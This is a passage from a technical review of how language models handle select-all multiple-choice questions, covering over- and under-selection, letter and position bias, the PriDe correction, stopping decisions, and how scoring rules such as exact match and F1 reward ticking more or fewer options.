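| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.84 | 81.3% | 42.2% | 4.9% |
| Gemma-3-270M | 0.90 | 69.0% | 20.2% | 0.0% |

Three of these seven models selected too many options, but most of the 29 models had higher precision than recall, which suggests that selecting too few was more common here too. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the smaller model selected about half as many options as it should have, while the larger one selected too many.

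These models seem to over-select for different reasons. Since 70% of the options are correct, picking at random would give a precision of about 70%. OLMo-2-13B reached only 74.2%, so it seems to have had little ability to tell which options were correct. Qwen3.5-9B selected 93.2% of the correct options, and its extra selections look more like the result of a lenient standard in a model that could identify most of the correct answers.

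Some of the counts may also be wrong. Huang and colleagues limited each answer to 16 tokens and recorded every letter from A to E that appeared, even if the model was rejecting that option. A model that began with a long introduction might reach the limit before giving all its letters. Gemma-3-270M averaged 0.90 letters per question, so the researchers recorded no letter on at least a tenth of the questions.

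SATA-Bench and TCMQA both suggest that selecting too many options on average is less common than selecting too few, but two collections aren't enough to show that it is rare in general. Evaluations that report only exact match can't help settle this. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, also reports precision and recall on its select-all questions.

Neither SATA-Bench nor TCMQA shows how many options the strongest current models select. The best models in SATA-Bench are now several generations old, and those in TCMQA were chosen partly because ordinary users can run them on their own computers.

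### Telling models how many options are correct

Xu and colleagues changed the prompt in several ways to see what would improve the results. The table shows averages over three models.

| Prompt | Exact match | Precision | Count difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.0% | 84.6% | −0.25 |
| With five worked examples | 28.4% | 76.6% | −0.42 |
| With the average number of correct options | 27.3% | 76.2% | −0.40 |
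| With the number correct for that question | 54.0% | 83.3% | −0.08 |
| Examine each option | 30.5% | 86.3% | −0.64 |
| Examine each option, with five worked examples | 30.9% | 85.8% | −0.48 |

Giving the models the number of correct options for each question raised exact match by 21 points, by far the largest improvement. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that models can often identify correct options but not how many there are.

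The survey explanation can account for this result, because someone who has ticked two boxes and knows that four are correct has a reason to keep reading. But knowing the number of correct options would also help someone who had weighed every option and was unsure how strict to be.

Telling test-takers how many options are correct also makes the question easier for anyone, including someone who guesses. A list of six options has 57 possible selections of two or more, but only 15 of exactly two. Some of the 21-point gain must come from this extra information, so the gain doesn't measure how much of the original error came from stopping early.

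Telling the models the average number of correct answers across all questions, 3.63, didn't stop them from selecting too few options, and it made more of their choices wrong.

Xu and colleagues also tested models without requiring them to decide how many options to select. They split each select-all question into several single-answer questions, each with one correct option and all of the wrong ones. A model got credit for the original question only if it answered every part correctly. Models did this for 45.5% of the questions, but selected exactly the right set for 33.0% when given the full lists. They could therefore identify all the correct options, one at a time, on many questions where they failed to select the right set.

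The models still got 46% of questions wrong when they were given the number of correct options. On those questions, they must have ranked at least one wrong option above a correct one, or selected more or fewer options than the number given. Reading further down the list would not necessarily prevent these errors.

MMDM (Massive Multitask Decision Making; Shen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. A model gets one of its 633 select-all questions right if it gives every correct option a higher probability than every wrong one, so it doesn't have to decide how many options to select.

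The best of the 28 models ranked every correct option above every wrong one on 36.8% of the questions, compared with 3.3% for random guessing. The models never choose how many options to select, so this result can't show whether they select too many or too few. But even if the best model knew the number of correct options, it would still get more than 60% of the questions wrong, because no cut-off can separate correct options from wrong ones when a wrong option ranks above a correct one.

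The difficulty depends heavily on the type of question. The best result was 91.3% on questions about selecting suitable tools or skills, which a model can mostly judge one at a time, but 20.6% on logic puzzles whose options refer to one another. These puzzles make up more than half of the select-all questions. In one puzzle, eight people each make a claim about whether other people's claims are true, and seven of the eight claims are true. All three models shown ranked the false claim above at least one true claim.

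Models often found one correct option without finding the rest. On 284 questions that all the models could process in full, the model with the best overall score ranked a correct option first 88.7% of the time, but ranked all the correct options above the wrong ones only 38.7% of the time. It would have scored much higher on a test that asked for just one correct answer.

### Going through the options one by one

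Xu and colleagues, citing the survey research on yes/no questions, told the models to evaluate each option individually before answering. The survey explanation predicts that the models should then select more options, because they would consider ones they had been skipping. Instead, they selected fewer, and the count difference went from −0.25 to −0.64. Precision rose slightly and exact match fell.

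This appears to be the opposite of the human result, but the printed prompts differ in more than the instruction to examine each option. The standard prompt says that there is "more than one correct answer" and asks for all choices that apply. The new prompt tells the model to "choose the best answer" from four candidates, although many lists are longer. It later refers to "the correct answers", but a model could reasonably interpret the opening as a request for fewer options.

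The two prompts with worked examples are somewhat more comparable, because both begin by asking for the best answer. With these prompts, adding option-by-option reasoning moved the count difference only from −0.42 to −0.48. This comparison is also imperfect, since only the prompt without that reasoning also asks for all choices that apply, but it suggests that the wording caused much of the larger drop.

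The instruction may also have added little, because the standard prompt already told the models to think step by step. With that prompt alone, GPT-4o went through all six options in the wheat-tender question, and a model that already does this can't gain much from the instruction.

The result still fits poorly with a simple version of the survey explanation. If models under-selected mainly because they skipped options, an explicit instruction to evaluate each one should have increased the number selected at least slightly. Writing about every option may instead make models stricter, which would fit the small rise in precision. A proper test would change only the instruction to examine each option.

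### Separate yes/no questions

Xu and colleagues came closer to the survey format in their tests of seven small models. While testing Choice Funnel, their method of selecting options one at a time, they compared first-token scoring of the full list with a separate yes/no prompt for each option.

| Model | Precision, list | Precision, yes/no | Recall, list | Recall, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 81.5% | 75.5% | 53.2% | 55.9% |
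| Phi-3 7B | 87.3% | 78.4% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 87.8% | 79.8% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Bloomz 7B | 66.1% | 39.8% | 50.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.3% | 70.3% | 47.4% | 65.6% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 78.0% | 51.1% | 30.8% | 81.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 72.2% | 40.3% | 45.8% | 89.5% |

With yes/no questions, six of the seven models found more of the correct options (higher recall), but in all seven a larger share of the selected options was wrong (lower precision). This looks much more like the human pattern, and here the errors can be measured because the questions have an answer key. Exact match still rose in six of the seven models, most for Phi-3, from 3.0% to 25.5%.

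Precision and recall give a rough idea of whether each model selected too many or too few options in yes/no form, which Xu and colleagues don't report. On a single question, recall divided by precision equals the number of selected options divided by the number of correct ones. This is only approximate for averages over many questions, but the ratio suggests that Mistral, Phi-3, Qwen and Llama still selected too few options, while Phi-4-mini-reasoning and the DeepSeek model selected too many.

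The DeepSeek model seems to have answered yes to almost every option, which survey researchers would call extreme acquiescence. The questions have about 9.4 options on average, so a model that always answered yes would select about 5.8 too many, and about 38% of its choices would be correct. The number of options the DeepSeek model selected differed from the number of correct options by an average of 5.7, and its precision was 40.3%. Its exact match rate was 0.1%.

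Its developers designed it to reason at length before answering, though, and the yes/no format required an immediate answer. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, the other reasoning model in the group, also selected too many options in this format. Their yes answers may therefore reflect the lack of reasoning more than a stable tendency to agree.

Bloomz answered yes to 42.7% of the correct options, with a precision of 39.8%. A model that answered yes at random to about 43% of all options would get similar figures, so Bloomz's answers seem to have depended little on the content.

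### Why the two tests disagree

The larger models selected fewer options when told to examine each one, and most of the small models found more correct options when asked separate questions. The tests differ in almost every respect, so these results don't contradict each other.

The larger models still wrote one list at the end and could leave out uncertain options, whereas each small model had to answer yes or no for every option without seeing the others. The larger models' written answers were also only 0.25 options short on average to begin with, so there was little room for improvement.

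The baseline for the small models was first-token scoring, which can itself keep the number of selected options low. Phi-3 selected about 1.2 options per question under this method. Its large rise in recall with yes/no questions could come from processing each option more thoroughly, or from no longer dividing its probability among the options. A fair comparison would need written list answers from the same small models and separate yes/no questions for the larger ones.

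Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave each of three decision models (Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions) the same questions in two formats, as lists and as separate yes/no questions. The models had to identify which tools a request needed, which passages supported an answer, and which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violated.

Munot tried many thresholds for turning the models' probabilities into selections and kept the one with the highest exact match for each model, question set and format. Even with its best threshold, the yes/no format did worse than the list in eight of nine comparisons.

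The number of options selected differs most on the passage questions, each of which has two correct passages, usually among ten. The last column can be calculated from the precision and recall.

| Model | Format | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | Passages selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | List | 0.03 | 84% | 90% | 2.1 |
| Jev | Yes/no | 0.13 | 52% | 85% | 3.3 |
| Liquid d1 | List | 0.02 | 82% | 93% | 2.3 |
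| Liquid d1 | Yes/no | 0.06 | 53% | 82% | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | List | 0.08 | 87% | 80% | 1.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Yes/no | 0.05 | 55% | 79% | 2.9 |

All three models selected about one passage too many in yes/no form, while their list counts were close to correct. The difference is in the same direction as in the surveys, but it depends on the thresholds. A yes/no threshold of 0.05 counts a passage as selected even when the model gives "no" a probability of 95%. With the more natural threshold of 0.5, the models would select far fewer passages, probably too few.

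The threshold can't explain everything, because in eight of the nine comparisons the models were also worse at ranking all the correct options above all the wrong ones when they judged each option separately. One of the passage questions suggests a reason. It asks which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin, and their birth dates are in two separate passages. A model given the whole list can identify both passages as necessary, but a model given only Sharapova's has to judge whether that passage supports an answer that also depends on Rubin's birth date.

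People answering yes/no survey questions don't usually face this problem, because the right answer to one question, such as whether they own a toaster, doesn't usually depend on the answer to another, such as whether they own a kettle.

Small changes in the wording of the yes/no question also changed the answers. When Munot asked whether each tennis passage supported the answer, GPT-6 Luna Decisions gave "yes" a probability of 0.47 for Rubin's passage and 0.00 for Sharapova's, so a cut-off of 0.5 would select neither. When he asked whether each passage was needed to answer the question, the probabilities rose to 1.00 and 0.87, but an irrelevant passage also got 0.80, so the same cut-off would select too many. This is only one question, but it shows that a model can go from selecting too few options to selecting too many even when the options, format and threshold stay the same.

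## How option labels, positions and stopping decisions shape a model's selections

A model can select the wrong options because it misjudges an option, favors a letter regardless of what it stands for, reaches the right conclusion but picks the wrong letter, or ends its list too early or too late. If A, C and E were all correct in the question about which of six topics fit a news item on a wheat tender, the model would have to judge all six topics, match the ones it accepts to their letters, write "A", go on to write "C" and "E", and then stop. Most research on these steps uses questions with one correct answer. It also mostly uses small open models, because researchers can inspect how they work internally.

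### Judging the options

A language model processes every token of its prompt, so it can't stop reading halfway down a list of options as a student can. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, as they processed four-option science questions. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. A probe could often predict whether the model would select an option from the activity at the end of that option.

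Another probe could predict which option the model would choose as soon as the model had read the last option. To find out whether the probe was detecting the option's position or its letter, the researchers shuffled the letters and left the options in the same order. The probe could still identify the chosen position at the end of the list, but the letter became readable only close to the point where the model writes its answer. This suggests that the model first settles on an option and then looks up its letter.

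A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so Wong and colleagues also copied internal activity from one prompt into another that had a different answer. Copying the winner signal at the end of the list barely affected the answer, but copying it at the last token before the answer had a strong effect.

One result complicates this two-step account. The researchers copied only the signal for whether an option was correct and measured how well this restored the original answer, with 1 meaning full restoration. Llama scored 0.87 when the signal went to the option with the same letter and −0.01 when it went to the option with the same content. The model's judgment of an option may therefore be partly tied to its letter from the start.

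If models also judge each option separately when several are correct, they may have much of the information they need before they write anything. But these experiments had only one correct option per question. On the wheat question, the model would have to keep track of three correct options until it had written all of their letters. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* found that models can also settle on a wrong answer before writing it.

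### Familiar wrong options

A model may also favor an option because it is well known. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each factual question. They measured each answer's popularity by its Wikipedia page views, then made several versions of each question with different wrong options. The table shows accuracy on 874 of the questions.

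| Model | Random wrong options | Wrong options all more popular than the answer | Wrong options all less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The researchers conclude that models systematically prefer popular wrong options, but some of their evidence follows from how they built the questions. On questions where every wrong option was more popular than the correct one, they found a strong negative correlation (−0.86 on average for 22 open models) between being right and choosing a popular option. A model that guessed at random would also show a negative correlation, because any wrong choice is more popular than the right one. Nearly all of the errors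 went to more popular options, which is weak evidence for the same reason.

Accuracy is a fairer test. When all the wrong options were popular, accuracy barely fell or rose for the four open models in the table. The researchers suggest that very famous names can be easy to rule out when they don't suit the question. These models' accuracy fell more clearly, by 3 to 6 points compared with random wrong options, when one very popular wrong option appeared with two moderately popular ones.

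Claude and Gemini lost 6 to 7 points when all the wrong options were popular. This would be good evidence of a bias, but other figures for them are inconsistent. In that version, Claude reportedly chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time and the correct option, which was always the least popular, 58.7% of the time. Both figures can't be right, because together they exceed 100%.

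Abdallah and colleagues also checked whether the models didn't know the answers. On questions they had already answered correctly without a list, five open models chose the right answer only 52% of the time when given a list with popular wrong options. Lack of knowledge can't easily explain those errors, but without the same figure for lists with random wrong options, we can't tell whether popularity caused them.

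The researchers tried to correct the bias by lowering the probabilities of popular options, which raised accuracy by up to 54.1 points. We can infer little about ordinary tests from this gain, because the correct option here was always the most obscure, so any rule that favors obscure options would help.

In another version, the correct option was "None of the above". Models chose it 11% of the time, compared with 34% for the most popular name. If the remaining answers were split evenly between the two obscure names, each got about 27%, so the models' bias against "None of the above" was larger than their bias toward the popular name.

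On a select-all item, a preference for familiar options could make a model select a well-known wrong topic and leave out an obscure correct one. This study allowed only one answer, so it can't show which error would be more common.

### Preferring a letter or a position

In a normal list, A comes first, so a preference for the letter A looks the same as a preference for the first position. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*. They tested 20 models and found that moving the correct answer could change accuracy substantially. Llama-30B got 53.1% of MMLU exam questions right with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

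The researchers measured selection bias by calculating accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was A, B, C or D, then taking the standard deviation of the four accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters so that each appeared in every position only reduced it to 5.1 points, although this should have evened out the accuracies if the cause were a preference for certain positions. When the researchers removed the letters and asked for the text of the option, the standard deviation fell to 1.0.

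This is good evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias came mostly from the letters. The results for the other models were less consistent. Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still had a clear bias without letters, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on two of the three tests. Without letters, the researchers had to score these open models by comparing the probabilities of whole options instead of single letters, which could have caused some of the change in bias.

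Asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to consider the options fairly didn't reduce its bias, and asking it to think step by step reduced the bias only from 5.5 to 4.5.

### The PriDe correction

Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe, which estimates how much a model favors each letter before it considers the options. It assumes that the probability a model gives a letter is proportional to the product of two parts:

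$$P_{\text{observed}}(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{debiased}}(\text{option})$$

To estimate the prior, the researchers rotate the options of a few questions so that each option appears once at each letter. They then average the logarithms of each letter's probabilities over the $n$ orders and rescale the results to add up to 1:

$$P_{\text{prior}}(d) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log P_{\text{observed}}(d \mid \text{order } j)\right)$$

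Every letter has been paired with every option, so the influence of the options cancels out.

Suppose a question has two options, wheat and sugar. With wheat at A, the model gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1. With the options swapped, it gives each letter 0.5. Averaging the logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$ for A and $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.22$ for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a prior of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

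On a new question, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Dividing these by the prior (0.75 for A and 0.25 for B) gives 0.8 and 1.6, or 0.33 and 0.67 after rescaling, so the correction changes the answer from A to B.

PriDe doesn't need an answer key, and rotating the options for about 5% of the questions was enough to reduce the bias on the rest. It usually also raised accuracy slightly, and it mostly changed answers the model had been unsure about. However, it can't separate a letter preference from a position preference, because the first option is labeled A in every rotation.

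The correction doesn't carry over easily to select-all items. Xu and colleagues adapted it for the seven small models they tested with first-token scoring, and exact match fell for all seven. For Mistral 8B, it fell from 14.7% to 8.9%. One possible reason is that their lists had up to 15 options, so the models may have given some letters very low priors. Dividing by a prior of 0.001 multiplies a probability by 1,000, which could turn a small estimation error into a wrong selection.

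### Later evidence on labels

Strong letter preferences still occur. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* describes a heavily compressed model that answered "A" on 98.6% of MMLU questions and scored 23.0%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers attributed the score to a collapse in ability until they checked which letters the model had chosen. The uncompressed model it learned from also favored one letter, answering "D" 59% of the time.

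On select-all items, a model can also select options with particular letters less often. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a Gemini model selected correct options labeled M 6.3 percentage points less often than correct options overall. This could be due to position, since M is always far down the list. Changing the labels to numbers raised the average exact match for three models from 33.0% to 35.5%, but it also lowered precision and made accuracy vary more across labels.

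Labels can also reduce a position preference. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, asked ten models to write multiple-choice questions instead of answering them. Llama models tended to put the correct answer at A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models at B, and Gemini models at B or C. Without letters, the models put the correct answer first more often. Perhaps a model writing an unlabeled list tends to start with the true answer, while the labels A to D make the list resemble an exam question, where the answer can be anywhere. Removing the letters may therefore reduce bias when a model answers questions but increase it when a model writes them.

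### From a conclusion to an option

A model can also work out the right answer and then select the wrong option. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) had people check the reasoning of five models as well as their final choices. The table shows results for 300 school math problems with five options, the last being "Something else".

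| Model | Reasoning correct, answer listed | Selection correct, answer listed | Reasoning correct, answer not listed | Selection correct, answer not listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.7% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.7% | 67.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.0% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46.3% | 10.7% | 42.0% | 5.3% |

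When the right answer was on the list, four of the five models selected it about as often as they reasoned correctly, or more often. Only the smallest model had much trouble turning its results into a choice. When the right answer was "Something else", GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80.0% of the problems but selected correctly on only 16.7%. Some models kept recalculating until their result matched one of the numbers on the list. Others made mistakes with decimals or units, or never stated a choice.

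A model can also choose correctly after faulty reasoning, so these percentages can mislead in either direction. GPT-4o correctly selected "Something else" more often than it reasoned correctly, probably because a model that reaches a wrong result not on the list will also choose that option.

These results fit Abdallah and colleagues' tests, in which models tended to avoid "None of the above." They suggest that models have more trouble rejecting every listed answer than matching an answer they have worked out to its letter. On a select-all item, however, the model has to match several conclusions to letters, which gives it more chances to fail to match one, a possibility Song and colleagues didn't test.

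### The first token and the written answer

Zheng and colleagues used first-token scoring for most of their models, although its result can differ from the answer a model then writes. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested whether written answers are also more stable. They shuffled the options and calculated the entropy of each model's answers, which is 0 if the model always chooses the same option and 1 if it splits evenly between two.

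| Model | First token and text differ | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, text | Entropy, first token | Entropy, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 43.1% | 1.04 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Written answers were more accurate and more stable than first-token answers for the three models whose first tokens often disagreed with their text. For the two models with the most disagreement, written answers also had less selection bias than first-token answers corrected with PriDe. So some of the selection bias reported in earlier studies probably came from the scoring method.

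Low bias in written answers can be misleading, though, because the model may have refused to answer. *Look at the Text* reports that Llama 2 7B had no measurable selection bias on 895 questions about moral scenarios because it refused all of them. First-token scoring would have recorded an answer to each question.

This problem also affects newer models. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models how many of 100 readers would answer a multiple-choice question correctly, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the allowed answers. The prompt quoted the question, which ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D. Qwen3-4B's most probable first token was one of those letters on 118 of 120 prompts. In one example, it wrote "A" and then gave its forecast of 50 on the next line.

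First-token scoring would miss that forecast because it rescales the probabilities of the five numbers, which typically totaled only about a thousand-trillionth. For three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at predicting which questions a reader would get right. They improved somewhat when the researchers started the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". Guo and colleagues recommend first adding up the raw probabilities of the allowed answers and treating a total below one half as a warning.

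*Attention Deficits in Language Models* similarly distinguishes failing to start an answer from choosing a wrong answer. On a select-all item, a correct first letter shows only the model's first choice.

### Continuing or stopping

After writing "A" on the wheat question, the model has to continue or stop, and it faces the same choice after each new letter. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

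$$P(\text{“A, C”}) = P(\text{A}) \times P(\text{C} \mid \text{A}) \times P(\text{stop} \mid \text{A, C})$$

*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* uses the same kind of calculation for models that choose numbers. Without the last factor, the probability of stopping, the result for "A, C" would also include longer answers that begin the same way, such as "A, C, E". Researchers also have to decide what counts as stopping, because a new line may end the answer or only separate two letters.

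A small chance of stopping early after each selection adds up when there are many correct options. Suppose a model selects only correct options and stops once it has selected them all, but continues only 90% of the time when correct options remain. With three correct options, it selects $1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 = 2.71$ on average, which is 0.29 too few. With five, it selects 4.10, which is 0.90 too few. If it instead failed to select each correct option 10% of the time, it would miss an average of 0.30 out of three and 0.50 out of five.

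Early stopping therefore makes the shortfall grow faster than the number of correct options. The shortfall also grew with the number of correct options in Xu and colleagues' tests, but their questions with many correct options covered different subjects from those with few, so we can't tell from the averages which kind of error caused the growth.

This example treats the model's choices as random. If the software always takes the most probable token, the list ends as soon as stopping is more likely than any other continuation. A model that reasons before answering may settle which options to select during its reasoning and only copy them into the final list. If it leaves out an option, the cause may be its judgment of that option rather than a failure to continue the list.

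*How VLMs Plan What's Next* directly tests how models that can read images continue and stop when listing the letters of matching picture panels. When the researchers started the list with the second matching letter, the model continued with the third in 92.8% of lists and went back to the first in only 2.6%. A model that skips an option near the top may therefore never return to it, even if it would have accepted that option.

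The researchers also found a small group of attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, that affected whether the model stopped a list. Changing these heads made every finished list continue and 96.8% of unfinished lists stop, while changing random heads had almost no effect. A simple picture task may be easier to control this way than a question that requires judgment.

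### Why probabilities fall after the first choice

Models often give nearly all of their next-token probability to the letter they are about to write. On the wheat question, a model with high confidence in A, C and E could instead split it fairly evenly among them.

In *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently*, Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 models that labeled texts with several emotions or moral themes. The larger and fine-tuned models often gave the first label a probability near 1 and the others almost 0, even labels they went on to write next. On one set of tweets, the second most probable label at the first step was not the next one written in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Labels skipped this way usually did not appear at all.

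A low first-token probability therefore doesn't mean that the model would reject an option. If the model gives A a probability of 0.97 and C and E 0.01 each, a threshold of 0.1 selects only A, even if the model would have written all three.

Ma and colleagues also compared label probabilities at steps where the model wrote its last label with those at steps where it went on to write another. The probabilities looked much the same, so they gave little indication of when the model would stop. But a model usually stops or continues after finishing a label, by writing either an end marker or a comma. Because the researchers looked only at label probabilities, they could have missed a clear signal at that point.

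They take their results as evidence that models choose labels one at a time instead of as a set, but this may be only partly true. Probes of the model's internal activity at the first label predicted its later labels poorly in two datasets but fairly well in the third, the tweets. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.76 for later labels and 0.84 for all labels. The model seems to have determined much of its answer by the first label, even though the probabilities didn't show it.

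Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a related argument in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* about models that write school tests. For fill-in-the-blank questions, a model had to list every acceptable answer. Rules that kept it from listing wrong answers made it leave out more right ones, and rules that kept it from leaving out right answers made it list more wrong ones. They attribute this partly to models listing answers one after another without looking ahead. But the same trade-off would occur if a model simply became stricter or more lenient about which answers to accept, so it doesn't show that the problem lies in deciding when to stop.

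### Choosing one option at a time

The Choice Funnel method of Xu and colleagues selects the option whose letter is most probable after a PriDe-style correction, removes that option from the list and prompts the model again. From the second choice on, the list also includes "None of the above", and the process ends if the model chooses it. The table compares exact match for three methods.

| Model | First token with threshold | Separate yes/no questions | Choice Funnel |
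|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 14.7% | 16.5% | 20.2% |
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Bloomz 7B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 2.1% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 8.9% | 0.1% | 14.4% |

Choice Funnel did best for every model. For Phi-3, it found 70.2% of the correct options, compared with 35.7% under first-token scoring. Removing the chosen option redistributes its probability among the others, so a strong first choice no longer keeps their scores low. These gains suggest that the small models could recognize more correct options than first-token scoring recorded. The comparison didn't include written lists, so it doesn't show that the models would have stopped too early in them.

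The method has a second way to stop. The printed algorithm ends the list when the latest choice has a high probability, although the researchers' summary describes stopping when the probability is low. The algorithm better fits their explanation, which is that the correct options share the probability while several remain, and the last one left gets most of it. But the Llama 3 models in Ma and colleagues' study often gave their first label nearly all the probability even when they went on to write more labels. With models like those, this rule could end the list after one choice.

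### Does single-answer training cause early stopping?

Xu and colleagues suspect that training on single-answer questions causes under-selection. Such training could lead a model to stop after one letter and to put nearly all of its probability on that letter.

Some of Ma and colleagues' results fit this idea. They gave the Llama 3 models ten worked examples in each prompt and varied how many had several labels. The share of answers with several labels roughly followed the share of such examples. Fine-tuning also tended to make the probabilities more concentrated on one label. But the first result shows only that models copy the pattern in their prompt, and fine-tuning can make a model more confident for reasons unrelated to the number of answers.

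*Koa-decision* proposes training a model to spread its probability over all the correct labels instead of putting it on one. This could make first-token probabilities more useful for select-all items, but it wouldn't test the explanation. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the same questions, varying only the share with several correct answers, and compare how often each copy stops before selecting every correct option.

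## How scoring rules reward selecting more or fewer options

A test-taker can weigh every option carefully and still mark more or fewer than are correct, because the scoring rule makes that the best choice. The number marked can match what skimming or careless agreement would produce, even though the test-taker saved no effort by choosing it.

### When another tick pays

Suppose a question has five options, A to E, and a test-taker gives them chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.1 of being correct. The chances are accurate and independent, so learning whether one option is correct wouldn't change the chances for the others. They add up to 2.45, which is the average number of correct options.

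If a right tick earns 1 point and a wrong tick costs $c$ points, ticking an option with chance $p$ changes the expected score by

$$p - c(1-p)$$

This is positive when $p > c/(1+c)$. If the penalty for a wrong tick is 1 point, the threshold is 0.5 and the test-taker should tick only A and B. If the penalty is half a point, the threshold falls to a third, so C is worth ticking too. At a quarter of a point, the threshold is 0.2 and D is also worth ticking. With no penalty, the best choice is to tick all five.

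The table gives the expected score for each number of options ticked, with the best score in each column in bold. The last two columns show exact match and F1.

| Options ticked | c = 1 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.25 | c = 0 | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 9.4% | 0.54 |
| A, B | **1.20** | 1.40 | 1.50 | 1.60 | **21.8%** | 0.71 |
| A, B, C | 1.10 | **1.58** | 1.81 | 2.05 | 17.9% | **0.73** |
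| A, B, C, D | 0.70 | 1.53 | **1.94** | 2.35 | 7.7% | 0.71 |
| A, B, C, D, E | −0.10 | 1.18 | 1.81 | **2.45** | 0.9% | 0.64 |

The test-taker knows the same things in every column. On average, ticking two options selects 0.45 too few and ticking all five selects 2.55 too many, but each is the best choice under one of these scoring rules.

*Multiple-Answer Multiple-Choice Test Items* (Duncan and Milton, 1978) works out strategies for test-takers who don't know how many options are correct. One strategy maximizes the expected score given the test-taker's beliefs, and another guards against the worst case.

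### Exact match and dependent options

Under exact match, the best set is the one most likely to be completely right. For A and B, that probability is

$$0.9 \times 0.7 \times (1-0.45) \times (1-0.3) \times (1-0.1) = 0.218$$

Each ticked option contributes its chance of being correct, $p$, to the product, and each unticked option contributes $1-p$, so ticking an option helps only if $p$ is above 0.5. Exact match can also favor a high count. If $p$ were 0.6 for all five options, the best choice would be to tick all of them, although only three would be correct on average.

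This rule of thumb can fail when the options depend on each other. Suppose C is a narrower version of B, so that C can be correct only if B is. Both are then correct 45% of the time, and B is correct without C 25% of the time. If nothing else changes, ticking A, B and C is exactly right about 26% of the time, compared with 14% for ticking only A and B. The test-taker should now tick C, even though it is still more likely to be wrong than right.

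When each tick earns or loses points separately, dependence like this doesn't matter, because the expected total depends only on each option's own chance of being correct.

Even a hint can make options dependent. Xu and colleagues tell the larger models that at least two options are correct. In the original example, this rules out the cases with fewer than two correct options, which raises C's chance from 45% to 51%. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong tick, C is now barely worth ticking. Under exact match, A and B are still the best set, with a 25% chance of being exactly right, compared with 21% for A, B and C.

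### F1 and the value of a lower threshold

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a selected set $S$ and a correct set $C$, it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2|S \cap C|}{|S| + |C|}$$

*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that when the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the highest expected F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5. In the example, the highest expected F1 is 0.73, so the threshold is about 0.37. C's probability is above it and D's is below it, so the test-taker should tick three options, one more than under exact match.

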